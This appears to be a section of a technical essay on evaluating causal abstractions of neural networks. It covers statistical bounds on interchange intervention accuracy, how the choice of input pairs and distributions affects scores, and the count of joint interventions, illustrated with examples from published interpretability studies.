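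The lowest loss a network can reach may be well above zero. Suppose we train the conjunction network to follow an algorithm for exclusive or, which outputs True when exactly one of its two inputs is True. The network's score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and no choice of weights can separate the True cases from the False ones. The best it can do is give both answers a probability of one half on every swap, for an average loss of $\ln 2$. At this minimum, the network still outputs False every time and is wrong on half of the swaps. The proof requires a loss of exactly zero, and any weaker condition would need a further argument like the one for cross-entropy.

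Some later work still uses the older wording. *CAuSE* trains a copy of part of a frozen image-and-text classifier, using one loss for differences in the weights and another for differences in outputs after a swap. It treats the copy and the original as causally identical when both losses "are minimized", and its theorem about the full explanation system takes this as a premise. But training minimises the sum of four losses, which needn't minimise each one.

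The swap loss in *CAuSE* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The copy can reach a loss of exactly zero by matching the classifier's probabilities, so the zero-loss theorem applies. The limit on errors doesn't carry over, because the targets are uncertain. If the target probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy reverses them, it picks the wrong answer at a loss of 0.0008. With targets like these, the copy could be wrong on every swap and still have an average loss of 0.01. The worked example in *CAuSE* has target probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, for which a wrong answer can have a loss as low as 0.066, less than a tenth of $\ln 2$.

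Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, state the guarantee correctly, for a loss "reduced to zero". They train a network to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, using a medical simulator of glucose and insulin as the high-level model. They warn that the guarantee does not protect against a flawed causal model, since training will align the network with whatever model it is given. They removed terms from the simulator's equations to eliminate feedback loops, so even a loss of zero would prove agreement only with the amended simulator.

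Their loss doesn't reach zero, and they acknowledge that the abstraction is therefore incomplete. But they add that the loss falls to single digits, "suggesting a good degree of causal abstraction". For 30 simulated test patients, the remaining error is about 1.1 to 1.3 mg/dL when predicting 30 minutes ahead and 2.1 to 2.4 mg/dL when predicting 60 minutes ahead, depending on which part of the network they intervene on.

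Errors of that size may well be acceptable for predicting glucose, but we can't use the theorem to convert them into a degree of abstraction. Esponera and Cinà use squared error on a continuous output, so a wrong output can add an arbitrarily small amount to the loss. A positive average means that at least one output differs from the simulator's, and all of them might. We can still bound the share of large errors. If the average squared error is 4, at most 4% of the swaps can be off by 10 mg/dL or more. Whether the errors are in "single digits" also depends on the unit. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, where the same errors would all be below 0.14.

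## How much can a finite sample of interventions establish?

A random sample of interventions can show that a network's outputs rarely differ from the algorithm's, but it is a poor way to show that they never differ. Even the weaker conclusion requires interventions drawn independently of each other and of the network's training. Experiments often break one of these conditions, which can make the usual error margins far too small.

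Once we fix the intervention distribution (the rule for drawing the base, the sources and the variables to swap), the failure rate $e$ is $1 - \mathrm{IIA}$. If we can't test every intervention, we can draw $m$ of them independently and count the failures. Asiaee (2026) treats IIA this way in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* and applies standard statistical bounds to it.

### Samples with no failures

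Each draw passes with probability $1 - e$, so all $m$ draws pass with probability $(1 - e)^m$. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \leq \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After $m$ draws with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/m$. The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate, this method gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time.

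In Geiger's tutorial notebook, the handcrafted hierarchical equality network passed all 2,048 sampled interventions. If the interventions were drawn independently, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.15%.

A small sample of interventions can miss a large fault. Before its training update, the conjunction network fails on six of its 32 interventions, or 18.75%. Ten uniform draws miss all six with probability $(26/32)^{10}$, which is 12.5%, and twenty draws miss them all with probability 1.6%.

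### Samples with some failures

If a share $\hat{e}$ of the draws fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on the true rate. With 95% confidence,

$$e \leq \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}$$

This one-sided version only limits how bad the network can be. Asiaee uses a two-sided version, which replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 40$ and also limits how good the network can be.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many draws. It is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 8.7 points with 200, the number of prompt pairs per seed in *Circuit Condensation*.

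Hoeffding's bound is valid for any score between 0 and 1, but it is loose when failures are rare. Each intervention either passes or fails, so we can instead use the exact binomial distribution. This means finding the failure rate at which a result as good as ours would occur just 5% of the time. For 1,000 draws, the two methods give these upper limits:

| Failures in 1,000 draws | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
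|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Neither method works for the average cross-entropy loss, because the loss on a single swap has no upper limit. A rare swap with an enormous loss could dominate the true average and still be missing from the sample. Counting wrong answers is safer, as is capping the loss at a fixed value before averaging.

### Why sampling is a bad test of exactness

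Suppose a hierarchical equality network fails on exactly one of the task's 531,441 double swaps. To rule this out with 95% confidence, we need about 1.59 million random draws without a failure, which is three times the number of swaps. Testing every double swap once would take a third as many tests and would be certain to find any failure. If we sample without repeats, we still have to test 95% of the swaps to have a 95% chance of finding the failure.

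If a million pairs were drawn independently from the 250 billion in the language inference training set and none failed, that would put the failure rate below three in a million. This is a strong bound on the rate, but about 750,000 pairs could still fail.

These sample sizes assume that one double swap can fail on its own, which can't happen in the handcrafted network. A double swap there sets the whole first hidden layer to one of 49 states, and the rarest states each account for one in 81 double swaps. If the network gave a wrong answer in any state, it would therefore fail on at least 6,561 double swaps, and 242 draws without a failure would be enough to rule that out. But anyone who knows this much about a network can check the 49 states directly. In a trained network, a site may be slightly affected by inputs that it isn't supposed to depend on, so we can't assume that failures come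 in large groups.

### Stopping early and choosing the best result

The bounds above hold only if we choose the sample size in advance. Fifteen clean draws would normally rule out a failure rate of 18.75%, because a network with that rate passes 15 in a row only 4.4% of the time. But if we restart the count after every failure, even that network will eventually pass 15 in a row. For the conjunction network before its update, this takes about 115 draws on average. Checking the results after each batch and stopping when they look good is a milder version of the same mistake.

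Asiaee deals with this using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and there is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate, so we can stop sampling whenever we like. The simplest kind divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. For a more efficient kind, we imagine a gambler betting against each candidate failure rate. If a candidate is correct, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. We reject a candidate if the gambler manages this.

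One of Asiaee's tests compares a network that classifies handwritten digits with an unmodified copy of itself, so there are no errors to find. Certifying an IIA of at least 95% still took 4,172 interventions with the simple method and 125 with betting. If the sample size were fixed in advance, 59 interventions without an error would be enough. When Asiaee kept only the 256 of 512 hidden units with the most variable activations, the estimated IIA was 99.0%, and certifying the same 95% took 6,888 interventions with the simple method and 252 with betting.

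We also need a correction if we test several candidate sites and report the best one, since one may look good by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates $K$, which changes the bound for a clean sample from $\ln(20)/m$ to $\ln(20K)/m$. For 100 candidates, the bound is $7.6/m$ instead of $3/m$.

### Pairs that share inputs

A pool of 100 inputs gives $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ ordered pairs of different inputs, but these pairs aren't independent. Each input appears in 198 of them, so one input that the network handles badly could make all 198 fail. Hoeffding's bound assumes independent samples, so even if we test every pair, we can't justify the 1.2-point margin that the bound gives for $m = 9{,}900$.

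To get a valid margin, put the 100 inputs in a random order and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. These 50 pairs share no inputs, so they are independent and Hoeffding's bound applies with $m = 50$. The failure share over all 9,900 pairs is the average of the 50-pair result over every possible ordering. Hoeffding's proof works by limiting the expected value of an exponential function of the error. That function is convex, so averaging over orderings can't raise its expected value, and the bound for 50 pairs also holds for the full set. For a pool of $n$ inputs,

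$$e \leq \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}}$$

where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. An average over all pairs from one sample is an example of a U-statistic, and this is the standard bound for it. With 100 inputs the margin is 17 points, about 14 times the naive figure.

The true error is often smaller than this, but the naive calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose the network mishandles 3% of inputs and a swap fails whenever its source is one of them. A pool of 100 has a 4.8% chance of containing none of these inputs, in which case all 9,900 pairs pass. The $3/m$ rule with $m = 9{,}900$ would then put the failure rate below about 0.03%, about a hundredth of its true value. The rule is safe with the 50 separate pairs, which give a limit of 5.8%. In general we can't improve on this limit, because it is exact for a network that fails whenever the base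 or the source is one of its bad inputs.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses this structure for diagnosis. It treats inputs as points in a graph, connects two of them when swaps between them succeed for every high-level variable, and looks for groups of inputs where the abstraction holds. A bad input is easy to see because it has few connections. But a group with no failures in the sample may still have failures outside the sample, so its failure rate needs a bound too.

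Joint interventions make the problem worse. A double swap uses three inputs, so a pool of 100 inputs gives 970,200 ordered triples, but at most 33 of them can be chosen so that no two share an input. With 33 triples, the margin rises to 21 points.

The million language inference pairs in the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues also share inputs, since each of the 50,000 bases has 20 sources. If we drew a test sample this way, with independent bases and new sources for each, we could treat each base and its sources as one draw. The margin would be 0.55 points, compared with 0.12 for a million independent pairs. When inputs are easy to generate, as they are for most synthetic tasks, using new ones for every intervention is simpler.

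### Why training pairs can't serve as test pairs

The bounds assume that the failure rate is fixed before we draw the sample. Training breaks this assumption because it adjusts the weights to give the right answers on the training pairs. A large enough network could memorise those pairs and fail on most others, and its results on the training pairs would not reveal this.

The 2022 vision results include a large gap between training and test IIA. Of the six networks Geiger and colleagues compared, one trained without typed swaps (those between different positions) had the highest training IIA, at 99.47%, and the lowest test IIA, at 16.88%. With typed swaps, the figures were 99.00% and 94.85%. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, though, because the training set deliberately left out certain digits in certain positions and the test set didn't.

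We can draw a conclusion from training pairs if we have a bound that holds for every network that training could have produced. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. If there are $K$ possible networks, the same correction as for $K$ candidate sites gives a bound of $\ln(20K)/m$ after $m$ independent clean training draws.

The conjunction network has seven adjustable numbers. If each takes 32 bits, there are at most $K = 2^{224}$ possible networks, and $\ln(20K)$ is about 158. With 10,000 clean training draws, the failure rate is at most 1.6%. A new clean sample of the same size would lower the limit to 0.03%.

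This approach gives no useful bound for a large network. BERT, the language model in the 2022 language inference experiments, has about 110 million weights. Even with a million independent training pairs, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2,400 on the failure rate, which is uninformative because a rate can never exceed 1. Sharper versions of uniform convergence exist, but testing on new pairs avoids the problem.

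We have to draw a new sample after making every choice that could depend on its results, including the weights, the site and when to stop training. If we look at the results and then train further, we need another sample. New pairs made from old inputs are enough for a claim about those inputs if we choose the pairs at random after training. For a claim about the task in general, the inputs must be new as well.

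### Variance in circuit discovery

Recent studies have measured how much interpretability results change when researchers repeat the analysis on different data. Most of this work studies circuit discovery, which searches a network for the small set of connections responsible for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested a family of common methods on three language models and three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They made 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples with replacement, and reran the whole search on each.

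Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8.

Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Averaging over many inputs would reduce that uncertainty, but a cutoff determines which connections the circuit includes, so small changes in scores near it can still change the circuit. The faster approximate methods add more noise, with standard deviations that often exceed the mean.

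A better scoring method can reduce some of this noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each set. The circuits found with their improved scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with the leading existing method, and often more. They also found that the same model uses different circuits for differently worded versions of a task, which a larger sample of one wording wouldn't reveal.

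In interchange intervention training, the researcher usually chooses the site beforehand, so there is no search to repeat. But training can give different results each time, and a test sample measures only one trained network. In their 2022 navigation experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds. On commands with a new combination of colour and shape, the average IIA was 70.6%, with a spread of 9.3 points between seeds. If each of the 7,195 test inputs had supplied one independent intervention, Hoeffding's margin for a single network would have been only 1.4 points.

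## How does the choice of input pairs change the result?

The same network can have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on one set of input pairs and 50% on another. IIA is an average, so it depends on how often each kind of pair appears. A uniform sample may contain many pairs that a network would pass even if its output didn't depend on the intervened site. A score on one distribution limits the failure rate on another only for pairs that appear in both.

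### One network, four scores

We can sort the 32 interventions on the conjunction network, with its original weights, by the effect that the swap has in the algorithm:

| Effect of the swap in the algorithm | Interventions | Network failures |
|---|---|---|
| None, because base and source are the same input | 8 | 0 |
| None, because two different inputs give the variable the same value | 8 | 2 |
| The variable changes but the output doesn't | 8 | 0 |
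| The variable and the output both change | 8 | 4 |

The IIA is 100% if we test only pairs in which the base equals the source, but 81.25% if we weight all 32 interventions equally.

We could also give equal weight to the cases where the algorithm's answer after the swap is True and those where it is False. The network gets two of the eight True cases right and all 24 of the False ones, so the IIA would be the average of 25% and 100%, or 62.5%. Finally, if we keep only the swaps that should change the output, the network gets four of the eight right, for an IIA of 50%.

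We can interpret these scores by comparing them with those of two networks that clearly don't implement the algorithm. One always outputs False. The other gives the right answer on every ordinary input but computes it outside the two sites, so swapping the values at those sites doesn't change its output.

| Distribution | Conjunction network | Always False | Sites have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
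| Base equal to source | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Uniform | 81.25% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced by the algorithm's answer | 62.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Only swaps that should change the output | 50% | 50% | 0% |

As the last column shows, three-quarters of the uniform interventions should leave the output unchanged. A network would pass all of these even if its sites had no effect on the output, so they can't show whether the network uses the site.

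Some swaps that should leave the output unchanged can still reveal a different fault. In two of the network's six failures, the swap should have no effect because both inputs give the variable the same value. The network's answer changes anyway, because $h_1$ also depends slightly on $x_2$, and $h_2$ on $x_1$. We would miss these two failures if we kept only the swaps that should change the output, so a good test needs both kinds of pair.

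Larger tasks have the same problem. In the 2022 vision task, if all digits are equally likely in each position, swapping the bottom-left digit changes the correct answer only 27% of the time, because the pointer digit usually selects a different position. Averaged over the four positions, 37% of swaps should change the answer.

### From one distribution to another

A result on one distribution can still tell us something about another. Let $P(i)$ be the probability of intervention $i$ under the old distribution and $Q(i)$ its probability under the new one. Suppose the new distribution gives no intervention more than $C$ times its old weight, so $Q(i) \leq C\,P(i)$ for every $i$. Adding up the weights of the interventions that fail gives

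$$e_Q = \sum_{i\ \text{fails}} Q(i) \;\leq\; C \sum_{i\ \text{fails}} P(i) = C\,e_P$$

so the failure rate grows at most $C$-fold. The same argument works for the average interchange loss, as long as the loss on a swap can't be negative.

When we move from the uniform distribution to the balanced one, the weight of each swap with a True answer rises from 1/32 to 1/16, so $C$ is 2. By the rule, the failure rate is at most twice 18.75%, or 37.5%, which is the rate we found. If we instead move to the swaps that should change the output, $C$ is 4 and the limit is 75%, while the actual rate is 50%.

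For any group of interventions that makes up a share $f$ of the old distribution, $C$ is $1/f$. A network with a uniform IIA of 99% could therefore fail on 10% of a group that makes up 10% of the interventions, or on all of a group that makes up 1%. We can't tighten these limits without knowing which interventions fail, because all the failures could be in the group we care about.

The rule gives no limit if the new distribution includes interventions that had zero weight before. A perfect score on pairs with equal base and source implies nothing about the other 24 interventions in the conjunction example. If the new distribution puts a share $z$ of its weight on interventions that the old one left out, the most we can say is

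$$e_Q \leq C\,e_P + z$$

with $C$ calculated over the remaining interventions.

Small changes in the inputs can make $C$ large, because a swap uses two of them. If some inputs become twice as common, and we draw the base and the source independently, pairs of those inputs become four times as common. For a double swap, which uses three inputs, the factor is eight. (All of this concerns true failure rates. With a sample, we first need an upper limit on the old rate and can then multiply that limit by $C$.)

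A sensible default for a test set is to draw half the swaps from those that should change the output and half from those that should not, sampling within each half as the natural distribution would. Then no intervention is more than twice as common in the natural distribution as in the test set, whatever the natural mix of the two kinds. By the same rule, the natural failure rate is at most double the measured one, and so is the failure rate in either half.

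Asiaee uses the same ratio of probabilities to correct for uneven sampling. Someone looking for failures may oversample the interventions that seem likely to fail, but a plain average over that sample would overstate the failure rate. Asiaee multiplies each result by the intervention's probability under the target distribution, divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. To limit these weights, the sampler draws from the target distribution some of the time. If half the draws come from it, no weight can exceed 2.

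This correction keeps the claim the same when the sampling changes, but changing the target distribution changes the claim. For example, Asiaee considers a test that swaps each high-level variable independently with probability $p$. The test measures agreement under mild changes when $p = 0.1$ and under much more severe ones when $p = 0.5$.

### Choosing sources for language inference

Geiger and colleagues chose input pairs with some care in their 2022 language inference experiments. The task, multiply quantified natural language inference (MQNLI), is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the sentences are "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The algorithm's intermediate variable is the relation between the two verb phrases. Here "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some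 bread". The algorithm combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences and outputs "contradiction".

For each of the 50,000 training bases, 10 of the 20 sources were meant to be "impactful", meaning that the swap changes the algorithm's label for the base. This is close to the half-and-half mix described above. Without this selection, many swaps might have left the label unchanged, because there are only three labels and the rest of the sentence can make the verb phrase irrelevant.

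The intervention site was a set of activations above the verb in the first sentence, tested at six layers of BERT. From layer 6 onwards, both task accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. The earliest layers gave lower scores.

One experiment compared swapping activations during training with data augmentation, which adds new training examples instead. Each new example was made by putting the verb phrases from one example into another, and the algorithm supplied its label. The network trained on these examples had perfect task accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so it had learned the task without storing the relation at the chosen site.

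The paper describes a half-and-half mix for the training pairs but doesn't give the mix for the evaluation pairs. If a network has perfect task accuracy and the site has no effect on its output, it passes every swap that should leave the label unchanged. The augmented network's very low IIA therefore suggests that most of the evaluation swaps should have changed the label, unless the swaps disrupted the network in some other way. If most of them should have changed the label, the trained network's near-perfect score is good evidence that it uses the site.

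In their notes on a separate navigation experiment, Geiger and colleagues say that how they paired inputs affected performance. They leave comparing different ways of pairing to future research.

### Typed swaps and the missing digits

The test set for the vision task, MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval (MNIST-PVR), deliberately differs from the training set. No training image has a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. All ten digits still appear in other positions, so a network that has learned to recognise digits and follow the pointer should handle the missing combinations.

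| Training method | Test task accuracy | Training IIA | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT with typed swaps | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT with typed swaps and digit classifiers | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The standard network got every test example wrong, which suggests that the test set is very hard. If some test answers had been digits that training allowed in the selected position, the network would probably have got a few of them right.

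The transfer rule explains how the gap between training and test IIA can be so large even without typed swaps. Every source in training is a training image, so an ordinary swap at the top right can only bring in a digit that appears there in the training set, which is never a 1, 2 or 3. Test swaps that bring in one of those digits had zero weight in training, so we can't infer anything about them from the 99.47%.

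Typed swaps cover the missing cases because they can move a digit from one position to another. They are possible because the algorithm's four intermediate variables all take values from 0 to 9 and their sites have the same shape. The loss covers all 16 pairs of source and target positions, 12 of which move a digit to a different position. For example, copying the activations for a 1 from the bottom left to the top right produces a combination that no training image contains, and the algorithm gives the correct output for it.

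Data augmentation does nearly as well without swapping any activations. It cuts a random quadrant out of one image, pastes it over a random quadrant of another, and labels the new image using the algorithm. This also puts digits into the positions they were missing from, and raises the test IIA to 92.00%. So most of the improvement in this task seems to come from covering the missing combinations, and only a little from intervening inside the network.

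The location of the sites may explain this. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into quadrants, each directly above the matching quadrant of the image, so swapping a quadrant of that layer is much like swapping a quadrant of the image. They also tried later layers and found them ineffective.

The method in the last row of the table adds a small classifier at each site and trains the network so that the classifier can identify the digit there. This improved the test scores when combined with typed swaps, but on its own it left the task accuracy at zero.

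### New commands and new routes

Geiger and colleagues' third experiment in 2022 used ReaSCAN, a task in which an agent on a grid is told to go to an object and the network has to output the full list of actions. They assigned sites to five variables of the algorithm: the object's size, colour and shape, and its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. They tested the network on four kinds of example they had left out of training.

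| Test set | Left out of training | Standard IIA | IIT IIA | IIA with IIT and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel colour | Commands for yellow squares | 44.26% | 70.63% | 70.73% |
| Novel size | Commands for small cylinders | 35.57% | 65.18% | 75.34% |
| Novel direction | Objects south-west of the agent | 0.00% | 5.24% | 11.79% |
| Novel length | Routes of more than 10 actions | 0.30% | 4.75% | 8.49% |

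In the first two test sets, the commands combine familiar words in new ways. For example, the training commands included yellow circles and red squares, but no yellow squares. Interchange intervention training improved the IIA a lot on both.

The other two need new kinds of output. The agent starts by facing east, so a route to the south-west contains three left turns, and the novel-length routes take 11 to 13 actions. On these two, the IIA stayed near 5%, though still higher than with standard training.

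Missing outputs may not fully explain the failure. The training data included objects to the north-west and to the south-east, so a swap can combine the westward distance from one input with the southward distance from another, which makes a route to the south-west the correct output. A swap that combines two long distances can also require more than 10 actions. The interchange loss could therefore have included both kinds of route, but the network still did badly when the base itself was a new kind of input. This may be because the network uses the command and the grid again while it produces the actions. After a swap, both still come from the base and may conflict with the new distance.

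The scoring is also strict, since one wrong action makes the whole route count as a failure. A network that got each of 12 actions right 78% of the time, independently, would score only 5%. So an IIA of 4.75% doesn't mean the network got nearly all the individual actions wrong.

### Choosing pairs since 2025

Recent work has paid more attention to which input pairs a test uses. Much of it concerns alignment search, which leaves the network's weights fixed and looks for a site where swapping activations changes the output as the corresponding swap in the algorithm would. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement activations, largely defines the task.

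In one of Mueller and colleagues' tasks, the network completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". If the counterfactual input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the network prefers the right name to a random name, which is different from whether it produces the right name. To keep results comparable, they give each input a fixed set of counterfactual inputs, only some of which change the correct answer. They also keep a test set hidden from people developing methods. For the Mary and John task, it contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

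**Targets that differ from both answers.** A swap that should change the output can still be too easy to get right. If the site holds the source's final answer, swapping it may make the network output that answer, which is often correct. In the conjunction task, it is correct for six of the eight swaps that should change the output, so a network that copied the source's answer would score 75% on them, compared with 50% for the conjunction network.

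With some input pairs, an intervention can pass by leaving the base's answer unchanged or copying the source's answer. Choosing pairs for which the correct output after the swap differs from both answers prevents this. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the algorithm adds the first two of three numbers and then adds the third. The base is (4, 2, 8), with a partial sum of 6 and an answer of 14. The source is (3, 9, 7), with a partial sum of 12 and an answer of 19. (The paper's figures for the source are one too low because it adds 3 and 9 to get 11.) Swapping in the source's partial sum should give 12 + 8 = 20, which differs from both 14 and 19.

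In the conjunction task, only two of the 32 interventions should produce an output that differs from the answers to both inputs. They combine the True from (True, False) with the True from (False, True), so the output should be True even though both inputs have the answer False. The conjunction network fails both interventions, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0% on a distribution that contains only these two.

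Scores can be very low when the target always differs from the source's final answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) used input pairs of this kind to test whether swapping one activation vector in a multimodal model would transfer an intermediate state between two problems. None of the 384 swaps produced the target, though 13 changed the model's answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used similarly careful pairs to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic. Within each pair, the carry into one column differs, and the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. The pairs are balanced by column and swap direction. The search used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test. The IIA on the final test was 1.6% in one version of the model and 12.5% in the other, or one and eight pairs out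 of 64. A site with no effect would score zero on these pairs, so the scores can't be inflated by swaps that should do nothing.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured how much the pairing itself matters. They used an *MIB* task in which a language model answers four-choice questions about an object's colour, and searched for a site in the model that holds the position of the correct option.

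Shuffling which source went with which base in the benchmark's list of pairs lowered the IIA from 91.40% to 90.06% when the site was trained on the algorithm's answers, and from 89.94% to 89.87% when it was trained on the model's own answers. Each test pair accounts for 0.8 points, so even the larger drop amounts to less than two pairs.

Reducing the variety of sources lowered the IIA more. It fell to 84.24% when the sources came from the 108 inputs that already served as bases. Random pairs from all 383 eligible inputs brought it back up to 90.84%.

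The pairing probably mattered so little because the answer to these questions always depends on the position of the correct option. Almost any two questions whose correct options are in different positions make a useful pair. In the conjunction task, only a quarter of random swaps should change the output, so a random sample contains far fewer useful pairs.

Muratore and Mathis also report that a random site of the same size scores 33% on this task. A random site should have almost no effect, so about a third of the test swaps probably leave the correct answer unchanged. If so, the site that scored 91.40% fails on at most 12.9% of the remaining swaps, by the transfer rule with $C = 1.5$.

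They then changed the labels of the answer options without retraining the site. With lowercase letters on both inputs, every swap worked. When only the source had digits, 92.4% to 95.8% of swaps worked, depending on the training method. When only the base had digits, 45.3% to 49.3% worked, although the model answered 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The site evidently holds the position in a form that carries over from digit-labelled questions, but the model doesn't rely on that site alone to answer them. A test with the original labels would not have revealed this.

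Many studies also drop the inputs that the model answers wrongly, which changes the distribution too. Muratore and Mathis kept them in an experiment on school science questions. After a swap, the model gave the source's own answer on 94.8% of all 589 pairs, and on 85.9% of the 111 pairs whose source it had answered wrongly. The rate on the other pairs works out at about 97%, so dropping the wrong answers would have raised the score by about two points.

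**Held-out tests in later training studies.** Esponera and Cinà generated 200 patients (183 adults, 10 adolescents and seven children) for their glucose network, using 160 for training and 40 for validation. They tested it on the simulator's 30 original patients, who were split equally between the three age groups. Children made up 3.5% of the generated patients and a third of the test patients, a share about 9.5 times as high. If both patients in a swap are drawn independently, a swap between two children is about 91 times as likely among the test patients. A low average loss on the generated patients would be little evidence of a low loss on such swaps, so testing on the original patients was worthwhile. But the two groups aren't fully independent, because the distributions used to generate the new patients came from the original 30.

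*CAuSE* tests its explanations of image-and-text classifiers by pairing each test input with the nearest other test input that the classifier labels differently, so the label should always change. It shifts the first input's internal representation until the classifier outputs the second input's label, then checks whether the explanation gives that label too. It doesn't give the second input to the explanation system, because a system that merely imitated the classifier would then do well. This method avoids pairs that should have no effect, but its scores aren't comparable with IIA because it tests shifted representations rather than interchange interventions.

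*Model Alignment Search* (2025), which looks for matching sites in different networks, measures accuracy after swaps on counterfactual data held out from the search. This guards against memorisation of the training pairs, but if the held-out data comes from the same distribution, it omits the same kinds of interventions as those pairs.

### Optimising over a set of distributions

We could require good results on every distribution in a set instead of choosing one distribution. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for a related problem. They take two causal models as given and learn the map $\tau$ that translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one. A model's environment is the distribution of its random background variables.

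They estimate the environments from data and then consider all environments within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the estimate. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their version penalizes each move by the square of its distance, so a radius of 0.1 allows every data point to move by 0.1, or 1% of the points to move by 1 while the rest stay put.

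The map they look for is the solution of

$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{\rho \in B_\epsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota \sim q}\big[e_\tau(\rho, \iota)\big]$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the estimated environment, $B_\epsilon(\hat\rho)$ is the set of environments within $\epsilon$ of it, and $e_\tau(\rho, \iota)$ is the mismatch between the two models under environment $\rho$ and intervention $\iota$. The maximum over environments gives a map's worst result, and the minimum over maps gives the best of these worst results. With $\epsilon = 0$, the problem reduces to ordinary learning in a single environment. Felekis and colleagues also derive bounds to guide the choice of $\epsilon$ and report that their method outperforms existing ones when the environment changes.

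An equivalent for interchange intervention training would adjust the network's weights instead of the map and treat the distribution of bases and sources as the environment. Unlike the transfer rule, it could cover inputs that never occurred in the data, because a Wasserstein ball includes distributions with weight on such inputs if they are close to ones that did occur. For the glucose network, these could be patients with slightly different meals or starting glucose levels.

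Including slightly altered inputs would help much less with the failures in the 2022 experiments. Replacing a 7 at the top right of an image with a 1, or a route to the south-east with one to the south-west, is not a small change. A ball large enough to include such inputs would also include a great many meaningless ones.

The method also averages over a fixed distribution of interventions, $q$. If most interventions drawn from $q$ target variables that rarely affect the output, making the environment worse won't necessarily correct that.

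Finally, Felekis and colleagues compare the distributions of the two models' results, while the interchange loss compares the two outputs on each pair. Matching distributions is a weaker requirement. If the four inputs of the conjunction task are equally likely, a network that outputs True only when both values are False will output True a quarter of the time, as the algorithm does, but it will be wrong on two of the four inputs. An interchange version of their method would have to compare the outputs pair by pair, as the existing loss does.

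## What is missed when only some variables and sites are intervened on?

A loss that swaps one aligned site at a time doesn't penalise a network for failing swaps that combine several sources, and a network can fail most of these while passing every single-site swap. The loss can also miss activations outside the alignment that affect the output, because a network can have these and still pass every swap of its aligned sites.

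### How many interventions there are

For $n$ inputs and $k$ intermediate variables, we can choose the base in $n$ ways. We then either leave each variable alone or give it the value it has on one of $n$ sources, which makes $n + 1$ options per variable. The total is

$$n(n+1)^k$$

including the $n$ runs with no swap. Only $kn^2$ of these swap a single variable.

| Task | Inputs $n$ | Variables $k$ | Single-variable swaps | All interventions |
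|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 4 | 2 | 32 | 100 |
| Three-bit parity (described below) | 8 | 3 | 192 | 5,832 |
| Hierarchical equality | 81 | 2 | 13,122 | 544,644 |
| Vision task with four digits | 10,000 | 4 | 400 million | about $10^{20}$ |

The last row counts each combination of digits once, regardless of handwriting. Including typed swaps, which move values between positions, would make the total even larger.

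Many joint interventions repeat simpler ones. In the conjunction network, a double swap takes $h_1$ from one source, $s_1$, and $h_2$ from another, $s_2$. The output depends only on $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the base has no effect. We get the same two values by running the network on $s_2$ and swapping in $h_1$ from $s_1$, and the algorithm's answer is also the same. A network that passes all the single swaps therefore passes all 100 interventions. The same is true of the handcrafted hierarchical equality network, where the 6,561 swaps of *Left* test everything that the 531,441 double swaps test.

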